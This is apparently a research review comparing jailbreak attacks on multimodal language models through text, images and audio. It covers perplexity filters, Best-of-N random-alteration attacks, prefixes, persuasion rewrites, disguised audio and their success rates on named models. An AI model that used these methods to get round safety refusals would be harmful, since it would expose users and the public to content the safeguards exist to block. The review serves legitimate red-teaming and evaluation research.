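If every pair of adjacent tokens has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. A prompt passes only if every run of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. If rare pairs have a probability of 1 in 10 million and the rest 1 in 100, a run with three rare pairs has a perplexity of about 13,900 and passes, while a run with four has about 72,000 and fails. An attacker can therefore use some gibberish, but not an unbroken string of it.

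The team tested five attacks on ten models from 2023 and 2024. Without a limit, PRS was the strongest, succeeding on 89% of requests on average, against 28% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. PRS puts the request in a template and improves some added tokens by random search, while PAIR uses an attacker model that writes in fluent English. The filter stopped nearly all the existing PRS and GCG prompts but had little effect on PAIR, so at first it seemed to reverse the ranking.

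Boreiko and colleagues then adapted each attack to use only wording that would pass the filter. PRS, the strongest attack, recovered to 82%, only seven points below its success rate without the limit. GCG recovered to 24%, and PAIR stayed at 13%. If a study applies a limit to finished attacks without letting them adapt, it measures how well they happen to fit the limit. The same is true for images and audio.

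The result also depends on how strict the threshold is. With a stricter threshold that let through only 95% of ordinary text, PRS had a success rate of roughly 25% at most on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 62% at the standard threshold.

But perplexity is a poor measure of what people notice. The filter rejected 0.3% of plain harmful requests in English, 37.7% of the same requests in French and 68.7% in Finnish, although a Finnish speaker would find the wording normal. The filter also passes a fluent request for bomb-making instructions, which would alarm any reader.

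A perplexity limit doesn't extend directly to images or audio, which have no shared vocabulary of tokens to count. Some models turn images or audio into discrete tokens, but each has its own set, so the counts would differ between models. Perplexity also measures a text by itself, whereas a pixel limit measures the distance from a particular original. Researchers could build a separate filter for each channel and set all three to reject 0.1% of ordinary inputs. That would inconvenience ordinary users equally across the three channels, but one filter might still let through changes that people notice easily while another blocked changes that nobody would notice.

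### How much noise an audio attack needs

Allowing more noise should make an audio attack more successful. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, found this on SpeechGPT, which uses discrete audio tokens. They first searched for tokens that jailbroke the model, then added noise to a recording until the model converted it into those tokens. A higher noise limit made the second step easier, and the success rate passed 93% at a limit of 0.1. They measured sound quality with an automatic score, not human listeners.

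*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) reports a less regular pattern. Its attack hides a jailbreak in a recording of someone asking about the weather. On Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, it succeeded 87.0% of the time with an amplitude cap of 0.2, 65.2% with 0.3 and 82.6% with 0.5. These percentages are consistent with 20, 15 and 19 successes out of 23 requests. Any recording that satisfies the cap of 0.2 also satisfies the looser caps, so the best possible attack can't get weaker as the cap rises. The dip at 0.3 must come from the search algorithm or from chance, and it shows that a graph of success against noise partly measures that algorithm.

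Those caps are also very loose, since 0.2 is a fifth of the loudest possible sample. All six listeners in a small test still recognized the question about the weather, but they didn't have to say whether they heard noise.

For stealth, *AudioJailbreak* hides the attacker's intent rather than the change to the sound. Its attack can speed up a spoken request or build the jailbreak on harmless speech, a sound effect or music. On Qwen2-Audio, with no effective cap on the noise, the one-shot ASR was 83.6% without a disguise, 79.8% at double speed, 67.5% with harmless speech, 88.2% with music and 94.4% with sound effects. The attack therefore stayed effective on this model when disguised, and music and sound effects raised its ASR.

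Thirty people then listened to samples and said whether each contained an instruction and whether it was harmful. They judged 83% of the undisguised jailbreaks harmful. When the jailbreaks were disguised with sound effects and music, listeners heard no instruction 90% of the time. They called 65% of the sped-up recordings unclear, and they judged 73% of the recordings disguised with harmless speech to be harmless. They could have given these answers even if the recordings sounded obviously distorted.

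People can easily notice that an input has been altered without noticing the message hidden in it. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal in recordings designed to fool speech recognition, but none heard the hidden phrase. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) sets an even looser standard, which is that the recording must remain usable. Its noise is comparable to that of a café or street, and listeners gave the sound quality an average score of 3.01, just above the paper's threshold for acceptable quality. The attacks in these papers could all be called hard to notice in some sense, but an attack could pass one paper's test and fail another's.

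### Asking people what they notice

The most defensible common scale is the share of people who detect the change under stated conditions. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes this for text. Judges read a shuffled mix of real and altered passages and guess which ones a computer has altered. An altered passage counts as unsuspicious if no more than a chosen share of judges, say 30%, identify it. Judges can do the same with images and recordings, so a 30% limit can have the same meaning for text, image and audio inputs.

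Researchers also need to know how often people flag inputs that nobody has altered. The table shows the percentage of inputs that people judged unaltered in the image study described above and in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), in which 25 people listened to attacks on speech recognition.

| Input | Altered | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Images, changes up to 8/255 | 72.6 | 93.1 |
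| Images, changes up to 16/255 | 58.0 | 98.0 |
| Audio, changes masked by louder sounds | 36 | 82 |
| Audio, other attacks | 2–14 | 82 |

Listeners rejected the original recordings 18% of the time, so a listener who rejects an altered recording hasn't necessarily detected the attack. These figures also don't show that images are easier to disguise, because the attacks had different goals and neither study matched the strength of its attacks to the other's.

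Equal pixel limits don't guarantee equal detection either. In a second test of images, ten people saw 40 pictures altered by four attacks, all with a limit of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and 30% from another. Everyone had to pick half the pictures, so these aren't ordinary detection rates, but they show that attacks with the same limit can differ greatly in visibility. Researchers would therefore have to measure detection separately for each attack.

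How easily people notice a change also depends on the test conditions. It is easier when they can compare the altered version with the original. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), listeners who compared the two preferred the clean recording 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Victims of a real attack rarely have the original and usually aren't looking for changes. A study should state how long people had, what screen or headphones they used and what they knew in advance.

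A search can take thousands of steps, too many for people to judge each one, so the attack also needs an automatic measure of how noticeable its changes are. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in behavioral tests that simple pixel distances are unreliable for this. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had more success with a distance computed by an image-recognition network, which had a correlation of 0.94 with people's judgments. That measure covers only images, and a search may exploit its errors, so people still need to check the finished attacks.

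### The cost of a common scale

To match attacks this way, researchers would make each one at several strengths, measure how often people detect it at each strength, and find the strength that gives the chosen detection rate. They would then compare the attacks' success rates at those strengths.

Estimating one detection rate to within five percentage points takes up to 385 independent judgments of altered inputs, and about as many of originals. Testing two attacks per channel at four strengths each would make 24 conditions and require roughly 18,500 judgments. In the *AudioJailbreak* test, people took an average of 17 minutes to judge about 30 recordings. At that pace, the study would take around 175 hours of participants' time, or about $2,600 at $15 an hour. The true cost would be higher, because several judgments by the same person aren't independent, and every new attack would need its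 own measurements.

Many research groups could afford to match text, image and audio attacks by detection rate, but no published study appears to have done so. Each existing test covers a single channel, and the tests measure different things. For attacks on an unsuspecting user, researchers can therefore report attack success in each channel alongside that channel's own limit on what people notice, but they can't yet say which channel is weakest at the same risk of detection.

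## What happens when one simple attack is run on all three channels?

Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues published in December 2024, is the closest thing to a matched test of all three channels for attackers who don't need to hide the attack from anyone. The attack randomly changes a harmful request, sends it, and repeats with new changes until a response counts as harmful or the attempts run out. It uses no gradients, surrogate model or attacker model, so it needs only black-box access and very little computation in every channel.

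The team tested the same 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list, in all three channels. For text, they scrambled letters, changed some characters and capitalized others at random. For images, they drew the request as lettering over colored blocks and varied its font, size, color and position. For audio, people read the requests aloud, and software changed the speed, pitch and volume and mixed in background sounds. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the team checked every response it flagged. They counted any relevant harmful information as a success, even if it was incomplete. Each request got up to 10,000 attempts as text and 7,200 as an image or recording.

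A single alteration does little to raise the attack's success rate. In audio, Hughes and colleagues found that it added at most about five percentage points, and *Jailbreak-AudioBench* reports gains of less than 1.7 points on GPT-4o's audio model. The attack is strong because it tries thousands of random combinations.

### The results on each model

The table shows the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded within 7,200 attempts. The last column is an estimate of how many text attempts would be needed to match the image result, interpolated from the team's published text results at seven attempt limits.

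| Model | Text | Image | Audio | Text attempts that match 7,200 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 56 | 71 | 190 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94 | 67 | not tested | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77 | 33 | no audio input | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92 | 88 | no audio input | 2,300 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48 | 25 | 59 | 600 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61 | 46 | 71 | 1,500 |

Images came last on all six models, but the order of text and speech depended on the model. Text was 16 points ahead of speech on GPT-4o, while speech was about 10 points ahead of text on both Gemini models. The image deficit also varied widely, even between models from the same company. It was 4 points on Claude 3 Opus and 44 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

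The paper gives two success rates for image attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33% after 7,200 attempts and 56% after 500. They can't both be right, because a request broken within 500 attempts still counts as broken after 7,200. Elsewhere the paper reports 31.6% after 6,000 attempts, which supports the lower figure. The 56% is probably a mistake, since it matches the model's result for text after 500 attempts.

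The channels differed more in how many attempts they needed than their success rates suggest. On GPT-4o, text attacks succeeded on 49% of requests after 100 attempts, while image attacks took 7,200 attempts to reach 56%. Text would have reached 56% after about 190 attempts, so images needed roughly 38 times as many. They needed about 3 times as many as text on Claude 3 Opus and 144 times as many on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

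The same calculation works for speech. On GPT-4o, about 740 typed attempts did as well as 7,200 spoken ones. On the Gemini models, even 10,000 typed attempts did worse than the spoken ones. If the trend continued, matching the speech result would take around 30,000 typed attempts, about four times the number of spoken ones.

### What the fitted curve measures

These exchange rates apply at one level of success. To describe the whole curve, Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula

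−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts per request and the logarithm is natural. With a single attempt, the formula gives a success rate of e^(−a), so a higher a means a lower starting point. The exponent b determines how quickly extra attempts help.

Suppose a is 3 and b is 0.3. The success rate is then 5% with one attempt, 22% with 10, 47% with 100, 69% with 1,000 and 83% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves −log(ASR).

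If two channels have the same b, their exchange rate is the same at every level of success:

N_image / N_text = (a_image / a_text)^(1/b)

If b is 0.3 for both text and images, and a is twice as high for images, an attacker always needs about ten times as many image attempts as text attempts to reach the same success rate. If b differs, that ratio changes with the number of attempts, and the curves cross. Suppose text has the values above, while images have an a of 6 and a b of 0.4. With one attempt, the image attack succeeds only 0.2% of the time, far less often than the text attack. The two success rates are equal at about 1,000 attempts, and at 10,000 the rate is 86% for images and 83% for text.

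Hughes and colleagues found that many models had similar values of b but differed more in a. Even modest differences in b affect how many attempts an attacker needs. Their text results between 100 and 10,000 attempts imply a b of about 0.38 on GPT-4o and 0.25 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At those values, an attacker would need about 6 times as many attempts to halve −log(ASR) on GPT-4o and 16 times as many on Gemini.

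*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where b comes from. If each attempt at a request has the same chance of success, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, much faster than the formula implies. The slow improvement across a whole list comes from requests with a tiny chance of success per attempt. For small x, the share of requests whose chance is below x is proportional to x^b. If b is 0.3, half of the requests with a chance below 1 in 100 also have a chance below 1 in 1,000, compared with about a third if b is 0.5.

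A channel with a low b therefore has more requests that the attack almost never breaks, which a one-shot success rate would not reveal. This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its success rate rose faster than the formula allows because the attack broke every request within its budget, leaving no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

The formula could let researchers compare channels with fewer attempts, which matters most for audio. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts per request with each of three text attacks and predicted the success rates at 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method that treats each request's success rate in the first 100 attempts as its exact chance of success.

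Forecasts are riskier when they extend to larger N. Biroli argues, based on tests of open text models, that b drifts upward as N grows. Hughes and colleagues forecast their final results from the first 1,000 attempts and were off by an average of 4.4 points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. With errors of this size, a forecast that puts one channel five points ahead of another could easily be wrong.

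### What the experiment left unequal

The attack altered the request differently in each channel. The text version garbled the spelling, the image version changed only the appearance of the words, and the audio version changed how the request sounded. There is no common scale for comparing the strength of these changes. Weak alterations give the attacker little variety, while strong ones can make the request unintelligible.

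The team also chose the alterations differently for text and audio. For text, they checked whether people could still understand the altered requests. For audio, they tested several strengths on Gemini 1.5 Flash and kept the one that worked best. They also found that using six kinds of alteration worked better than using four. This tuning may partly explain why the attack worked best through speech on the Gemini models.

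However, the audio alterations may have given the models less real variety. When Hughes and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so nearly all the variation came from the alterations, success fell more for audio than for text or images. They suspect that audio systems filter their input heavily, which would remove some of the added sounds.

The GPT-4o results have further problems. The team sent images to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at low fidelity, which may have made small lettering hard to read and so lowered the image results on those two models. This can't explain why images also came last on Claude and Gemini. Speech went through OpenAI's separate Realtime API, the service behind ChatGPT's voice mode, so the 16-point gap between text and speech compares two products that may differ in their safeguards as well as their input. According to a footnote, rate limits also restricted GPT-4o's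 audio results to 74 of the 159 requests, but it is unclear whether this applies to the 71% figure. The Gemini comparison is fairer because the same models received both text and audio.

Judge errors could also have affected the channels differently. The attack made no further attempts on a request once GPT-4o flagged a response as harmful. If a researcher later overruled GPT-4o, the request counted as unbroken, even though further attempts might have succeeded. More false alarms in one channel would therefore make that channel look more resistant. The team reduced the problem by automatically rejecting very short responses and those with phrases typical of false alarms in each channel.

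### Sending the request unaltered

To find out how much the alterations contributed, Hughes and colleagues also sent each plain request 500 times. In text, the altered requests succeeded 3.5 times as often as the plain ones on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 22 times as often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures assume the paper's discussion swaps the GPT-4o and Claude results, as its cost table suggests. The plain requests would then have succeeded about 19% of the time on GPT-4o, 7% on Gemini and 3% on Claude, counting a request as successful if any of its 500 attempts worked.

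Requests shown as plain images, with white lettering on a black background, never got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals in 500 attempts. The alterations therefore accounted for all of the image attack's success in this test.

For speech, the alterations multiplied the success rate by 3 on GPT-4o and by 4.75 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Gemini figure is higher than the 3.5 for text, so the alterations made the ratio of the speech success rate to the text success rate about a third larger than it was for plain requests.

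These baselines also depend on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with open models that collected 100 responses to each unchanged text request. Every request succeeded at least once under a keyword-based judge, compared with 50% under a judge based on a language model.

### Adding a prefix

Hughes and colleagues then strengthened the attack by adding a prefix to each request. They found most of the prefixes with an automated search, but for text attacks on Claude they used a series of example conversations as the prefix. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded within 6,000 attempts, without and with the prefix.

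| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.2 → 96.9 | 54.1 → 81.8 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.2 → 89.2 | 31.6 → 70.3 | no audio input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.7 → 56.6 | not reported | 59.1 → 87.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.9 → 93.7 | 45.3 → 100 | 70.4 → 94.3 |

Adding a prefix moved images from last place to first on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Three attempts with the prefix matched the image result that had taken 6,000 without it. The low success rate for images without a prefix was therefore due more to a weak attack than to a well-protected channel. Part of the gain may have come from better legibility, because the team fixed the size and position of the lettering to make room for the prefix. Each channel also had its own prefix, and some prefixes may have been better than others.

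In another test, the team collected 164 prefixes and tried the same wording on the Gemini models as both text and synthetic speech. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average prefix succeeded on 33.8% of requests when spoken and 5.4% when typed. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the averages were 5.8% and 1.4%. When the team used a different random prefix for each attempt on Flash, it needed an average of 3 spoken attempts or 63 typed ones to succeed on half of the requests.

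This is stronger evidence than the original ten-point lead that speech was a weak channel on these models, but the choice of prefixes probably favored speech. The team found the prefixes by attacking Flash through both channels and kept only those that worked on at least three of the four requests in a small test. Since the average typed success rate was so low, most of the prefixes probably passed that test in speech. The researchers looked for features that would explain why some worked much better aloud, but found no clear pattern.

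### Newer models

All the models in the three-channel comparison date from 2024 or earlier and are now obsolete. The follow-up studies cover one or two channels at a time, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the same rankings hold.

Text has received the most attention. The 2025 conference version of the Best-of-N paper adds OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to the models the attack broke. In an online discussion, Hughes and colleagues gave a success rate of 69.2% for the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, close to the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Feng, Liu and colleagues ran the text attack on GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, with 159 HarmBench requests. It succeeded on 92.6% or 88.6% of them within 1,000 attempts, depending on the judge. In the original study, the attack reached 85.1% on GPT-4o mini with the same number of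 attempts, so the newer model was not clearly safer against it.

More recent models resisted the text attack well in the tests by He and colleagues, but those tests stopped at 20 attempts, so they reveal little about a longer attack. In the original experiment, the text attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded on 7.7% of requests after 50 attempts and 49.7% after 10,000.

For audio, the choice of alterations has mattered as much as their number. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, ran two versions of Best-of-N on ten open models, using 100 requests. One version changed the recording with effects such as noise, pitch and echo, much as Hughes and colleagues had done, and succeeded on 22.3% of requests. The other varied the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age and speed, and succeeded on 45.8%. Plain speech succeeded on 7.1%. A study comparing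 text with only one of these audio attacks could therefore reach a very different conclusion depending on which it used. Translating a request also changes its wording, so the stronger version varied more than the sound.

Companies' speech models still differed widely in 2025. In *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark for audio models, GPT-4o's audio model refused 99.4% of spoken jailbreaks, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The jailbreaks came from an earlier paper on attacking GPT-4o, and *AHELM* suggests OpenAI may have patched its models against them. The test had no typed version, so it can't show whether speech was still weaker than text on Gemini.

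*Now You Hear Me* compares text and speech using a storytelling jailbreak. On one set of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash, the attack succeeded 73% of the time when typed and 86% in the enhanced audio version, which agrees with the Best-of-N results for Gemini. The audio version also did better on GPT-4o Realtime, by 66.7% to 40.0% on another set, but Best-of-N worked better on GPT-4o as text. Whether text or speech works better can therefore depend on the attack as well as the model.

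## Do attacks built for audio beat text attacks read aloud?

In the Best-of-N tests, randomly altered speech beat randomly altered text on Gemini but not on GPT-4o. Any attack designed for audio also has to be compared with a text jailbreak read aloud by a text-to-speech program.

### The same jailbreaks typed and spoken

Chen and colleagues tested this on five omni-models, models trained to take text, images and audio together. Four were open models (Qwen3-Omni, InteractiveOmni and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni), and the fifth was a June 2025 version of GPT-4o's audio model. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public list.

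The team ran three text attacks, first typed and then spoken by a synthetic voice. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies as it runs, and ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, such as improving a piece of code. The team compared them with four attacks from papers on audio. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, which rate from 0 to 1 how specifically and convincingly a response complies with the harmful request. It also gives the maximum number of attempts the team allowed each attack per request.

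| Attack | What the attacker changes | Attempts | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Nothing | 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PAP | Wording | 25 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Wording | 20 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| ReNeLLM | Wording and layout | 20 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Dialogue attack | Wording, plus a typed prompt | 1 | – | 0.62 |
| SSJ | One word spelled aloud, the rest typed | 1 | – | 0.62 |
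| VoiceJailbreak | Wording | 3 | – | 0.24 |
| Speech editing | Sound | 10 | – | 0.23 |

The three typed jailbreaks did best, and all of them were weaker when read aloud. Spoken PAP still scored higher than any of the four audio attacks. Spoken AutoDAN-Turbo scored about the same as SSJ and the dialogue attack, and spoken ReNeLLM scored well below them.

The division between text attacks and audio attacks is also not entirely clear. VoiceJailbreak comes from a paper about audio, but it relies on a fictional story, so it is a spoken text attack. In the dialogue attack, a language model writes a conversation between two speakers before the synthetic voice reads it. Of the four, only speech editing changes just the sound of the request, using effects such as accents, noise and speed, and it had the lowest score. In this experiment, changing the words helped attackers much more than changing the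 sound.

The two audio attacks that scored 0.62 both need a typed prompt alongside the recording, so an attacker who can only speak to the model can't use them. An attacker who can type could use AutoDAN-Turbo instead and score 0.87.

Spoken PAP beat all the audio attacks on four of the five models. The exception was InteractiveOmni, where the spoken text attacks scored only 0.21 to 0.35, compared with 0.63 for SSJ and 0.69 for the dialogue attack. Typed jailbreaks worked well on this model (0.68 to 0.94), so SSJ and the dialogue attack may have scored higher because part of each is typed.

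### How much a jailbreak can lose when spoken

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why text jailbreaks carry over to speech. If spoken and typed words produced identical vectors inside the model, it would respond identically to both. The paper puts a limit on how far the responses can differ when the vectors are merely close, as training aims to make them:

|P_audio − P_text| ≤ √(δ/2)

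P_audio and P_text are the probabilities of an unsafe response to the spoken and typed versions of a set of jailbreaks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence δ measures how easily the vectors from speech can be told apart from those from text. It is zero if they have the same distribution.

Each vector gives the model some chance of an unsafe response, between 0 and 1, and P_audio and P_text are the averages of that chance over the two sets of vectors. The proof uses the fact that the averages of any quantity between 0 and 1 can differ by no more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(δ/2). When δ is 2 or more, this limit is at least 1 and adds no restriction, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

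To estimate δ, the team trained a simple classifier to guess whether a vector came from speech or text, then averaged its log odds over recordings it had not seen. A δ of 0.02 corresponds to typical odds of about 1.02 to 1, which is almost a guess, and a δ of 3.33 to odds of about 28 to 1. The same limit applies to average StrongREJECT scores, which also lie between 0 and 1, so the estimates can be checked against the results.

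| Model and attack | Estimated δ | Largest possible gap | Typed | Spoken | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni, PAP | 3.40 | No limit | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni, ReNeLLM | 3.37 | No limit | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
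| InteractiveOmni, AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | No limit | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The results are consistent with the inequality, but only the first two rows test it. They are also a weak test of the explanation. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM's divergence is 15 times AutoDAN-Turbo's, yet the two attacks lost almost the same amount when spoken. On InteractiveOmni, the attack with the smallest divergence lost the most.

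The estimate of δ is probably too low, which makes the close match for PAP (0.09 against a limit of 0.10) less impressive. The team compressed the vectors to 15 dimensions before training the classifier. Compression can hide differences between speech and text but can't create them, and the model uses all the dimensions. If the true divergence were 0.2, the limit would be 0.32.

ReNeLLM's high divergence plausibly arises because its prompts depend on quotation marks, brackets and line breaks, which a synthetic voice skips or reads out as words. Its score fell less on Qwen3-Omni (0.88 to 0.74) and GPT-4o (0.80 to 0.69), which the paper describes as the most capable of the five models.

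The inequality compares the same words in two channels, so it also works in the other direction. If δ is small, a model that refuses typed requests must also refuse most of the spoken versions. This guarantee doesn't cover attacks that alter the sound itself, because added noise can move a recording's vectors far from those of the text and so increase δ. The theory therefore explains why spoken text is a good baseline, but it doesn't show that audio attacks can't beat it.

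### Unequal attempts and preselected prompts

The text attacks had up to 20 or 25 attempts per request to find a working prompt, while speech editing had ten variants, VoiceJailbreak three templates, and SSJ and the dialogue attack one recording each. These unequal limits could affect the order of the top attacks. If SSJ's 0.62 is treated as a success rate, a second recording that worked on a quarter of the requests where the first failed would put SSJ ahead of spoken PAP. The limits are less likely to explain speech editing's low score of 0.23, since it had ten attempts.

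The spoken text attacks were also at a disadvantage because the team generated them as text and then converted them to speech, so they could not be adjusted based on how the model responded to the recordings.

An attacker who can only speak to the target also cannot use text attacks that search by typing to it. To test this case, Chen and colleagues prepared the jailbreaks on a surrogate model, Qwen3-Omni, and played them to the other four models. The spoken text attacks averaged 0.71 for PAP, 0.58 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 0.48 for ReNeLLM, while the audio attacks averaged 0.27 for VoiceJailbreak and 0.21 for speech editing.

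But the team transferred only prompts that had scored at least 0.75 on the surrogate, whereas it tested VoiceJailbreak and speech editing on all 100 requests. This kind of selection tends to remove the hardest requests, and it seems to have done so here. On the same four models, spoken ReNeLLM averaged 0.48 with transferred prompts and only 0.38 with prompts made for each target, although prompts made for a different model would not normally do better.

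Preselection exaggerates the lead of the spoken text attacks, but they stay ahead after a rough correction. Each text attack had more than 70 successful prompts to transfer. If each had exactly 70, and the 30 missing requests had all scored zero, the averages would fall to 0.50 for PAP, 0.41 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 0.34 for ReNeLLM, all still above VoiceJailbreak and speech editing. The spoken text attacks also seem to have needed only one call to the target per request, compared with three for VoiceJailbreak and ten for speech editing.

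PAP does not lead on every model, though. On InteractiveOmni, its corrected score is 0.28, below VoiceJailbreak's 0.36. VoiceJailbreak is also text read aloud, so this result is not evidence that attacks on the sound itself are stronger.

### What is behind AdvWave's 96%

Peng and colleagues appear to have found the opposite in JALMBench, their benchmark of 12 audio models. They report that attacks designed for audio generally succeed more often than spoken text attacks, and that the strongest of them, AdvWave, succeeded on 96.2% of requests. The models include GPT-4o's audio model from December 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the rates are for an earlier generation, but the comparison between attacks is still useful.

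AdvWave began as a white-box attack that uses gradients to optimize the sound, but the 96.2% comes from a black-box version. In that version, GPT-4o rewrites the request as text, a synthetic voice reads it aloud, and GPT-4o rates the target's response and tries again, for up to 30 rounds. None of these steps optimizes the sound, so this version is a text attack read aloud.

The table shows success rates on 246 requests, averaged over the 12 models. Besides PAP and AdvWave, three attacks change the wording. ICA uses example conversations, DeepInception uses nested stories and DAN uses role-play.

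| Attack | What the attacker changes | Attempts | Typed (%) | Spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave, black-box | Wording | Up to 30, with feedback | – | 96.2 |
| PAP | Wording | 40 | 86.3 | 90.4 |
| ICA | Wording | 3 | 15.6 | 42.3 |
| DAN | Wording | 1 | 33.2 | 22.8 |
| DeepInception | Wording | 1 | 36.8 | 21.8 |
| Best-of-N | Sound | 600 | – | 88.9 |
| Audio edits | Sound | 18 | – | 54.2 |
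| SSJ | One word spelled aloud, the rest typed | 1 | – | 45.4 |

The benchmark counts AdvWave as an audio attack. With that grouping, the four audio attacks average 71% and the four spoken text attacks average 44%. Moving AdvWave to the other group changes the averages to 63% and 55%. The remaining difference is weak evidence that sound itself matters, because DAN and DeepInception had one attempt per request and Best-of-N had 600.

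AdvWave had no more access to the models than the text attacks in the table, since none of them used weights or gradients. But it made more use of that access, because it could revise each prompt based on the model's response to the previous one, whereas PAP's 40 prompts were fixed in advance. AdvWave needed an average of 4.3 rounds for a success, compared with 12.7 for PAP and 57.7 for Best-of-N.

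AdvWave also received ratings from the same model, with the same instructions, that Peng and colleagues used to score the final results. An attack that uses its judge's ratings may get higher scores without producing more harmful responses. A human check of 180 responses found only three that the judge had wrongly counted as successes. That is reassuring, but the sample covered every attack, so few of the responses came from AdvWave.

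The benchmark also tests whether optimizing the sound adds anything. On three open models, the team ran the white-box version of AdvWave, with full access to the weights and no requirement to disguise the change. It succeeded on 88.2% of requests on LLaMA-Omni, 82.9% on Qwen2-Audio and 72.4% on SpeechGPT. Spoken PAP, which uses 40 paragraphs of persuasive prose read by a synthetic voice and needs no access to the weights, had higher success rates on all three models, at 94.7%, 93.5% and 93.1% respectively.

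Best-of-N, a sound attack, made 15 times as many attempts as spoken PAP, but beat it on only six of the 12 models and lost on the other six. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, Best-of-N succeeded on 97.6% of requests and spoken PAP on 83.7%. On GPT-4o, Best-of-N succeeded on 65.4% and spoken PAP on 82.9%.

The best result for an attack designed for audio is also on Gemini, where SSJ succeeded on 93.9% of requests with a single attempt, while typed PAP needed 40 attempts to reach 77.6%. The test doesn't show how much the audio contributed, because SSJ also removes the most incriminating word from the typed request and has the model piece it together from spoken letters. A typed version that spells out the same word would separate the effect of the spelling from the effect of the audio, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

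### Jailbreaks too long to hear

The strongest evidence against reading text attacks aloud comes from *AudioJailbreak*, which argues that text attacks don't carry over to models that process sound directly. It tested five text attacks with 50 harmful requests on Mini-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT. On average, the attacks succeeded on 42.7% of requests when typed and 9.1% when spoken. On most of these models, the spoken attacks did worse than the plain request read aloud.

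Each jailbreak got ten attempts in each channel and counted as a success if any attempt worked. The rule is the same for both channels, but it makes both success rates higher than they would be with a single attempt. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, the 9.1% rate would correspond to about 1% per attempt and the 42.7% rate to about 5%.

These jailbreaks failed mainly because the recordings were too long for the models to process in full, not because the models recognized and refused them. The recordings averaged at least 41 seconds, and many speech encoders are limited to 30. SpeechGPT has no such encoder, but it accepts at most 512 tokens, and the recordings needed at least twice that many. In one example, Qwen2-Audio answered a sample question from the beginning of the recording and ignored the real request at the end.

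JALMBench shows the same effect with ICA, which puts sample questions and answers before the request. ICA's success rate in speech fell from 30.9% with one sample to 10.6% with three, and the three-sample recordings averaged five and a half minutes. DAN and DeepInception also weakened when spoken, but PAP did not. The results in *AudioJailbreak* therefore apply mainly to long templates on models that accept only short audio. An attacker can use a shorter prompt, and a developer who lets the model accept longer audio will remove the protection.

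GCG, the fifth text attack, failed for a different reason. About 7% of the characters in its strings were punctuation, which a synthetic voice doesn't pronounce, and many of the words weren't real. When the team ran the spoken strings through a transcription program, the word error rate was 49%. Chen and colleagues write that jailbreaks are guaranteed to transfer to systems that transcribe speech before processing it, but this holds only if the transcript matches the original text.

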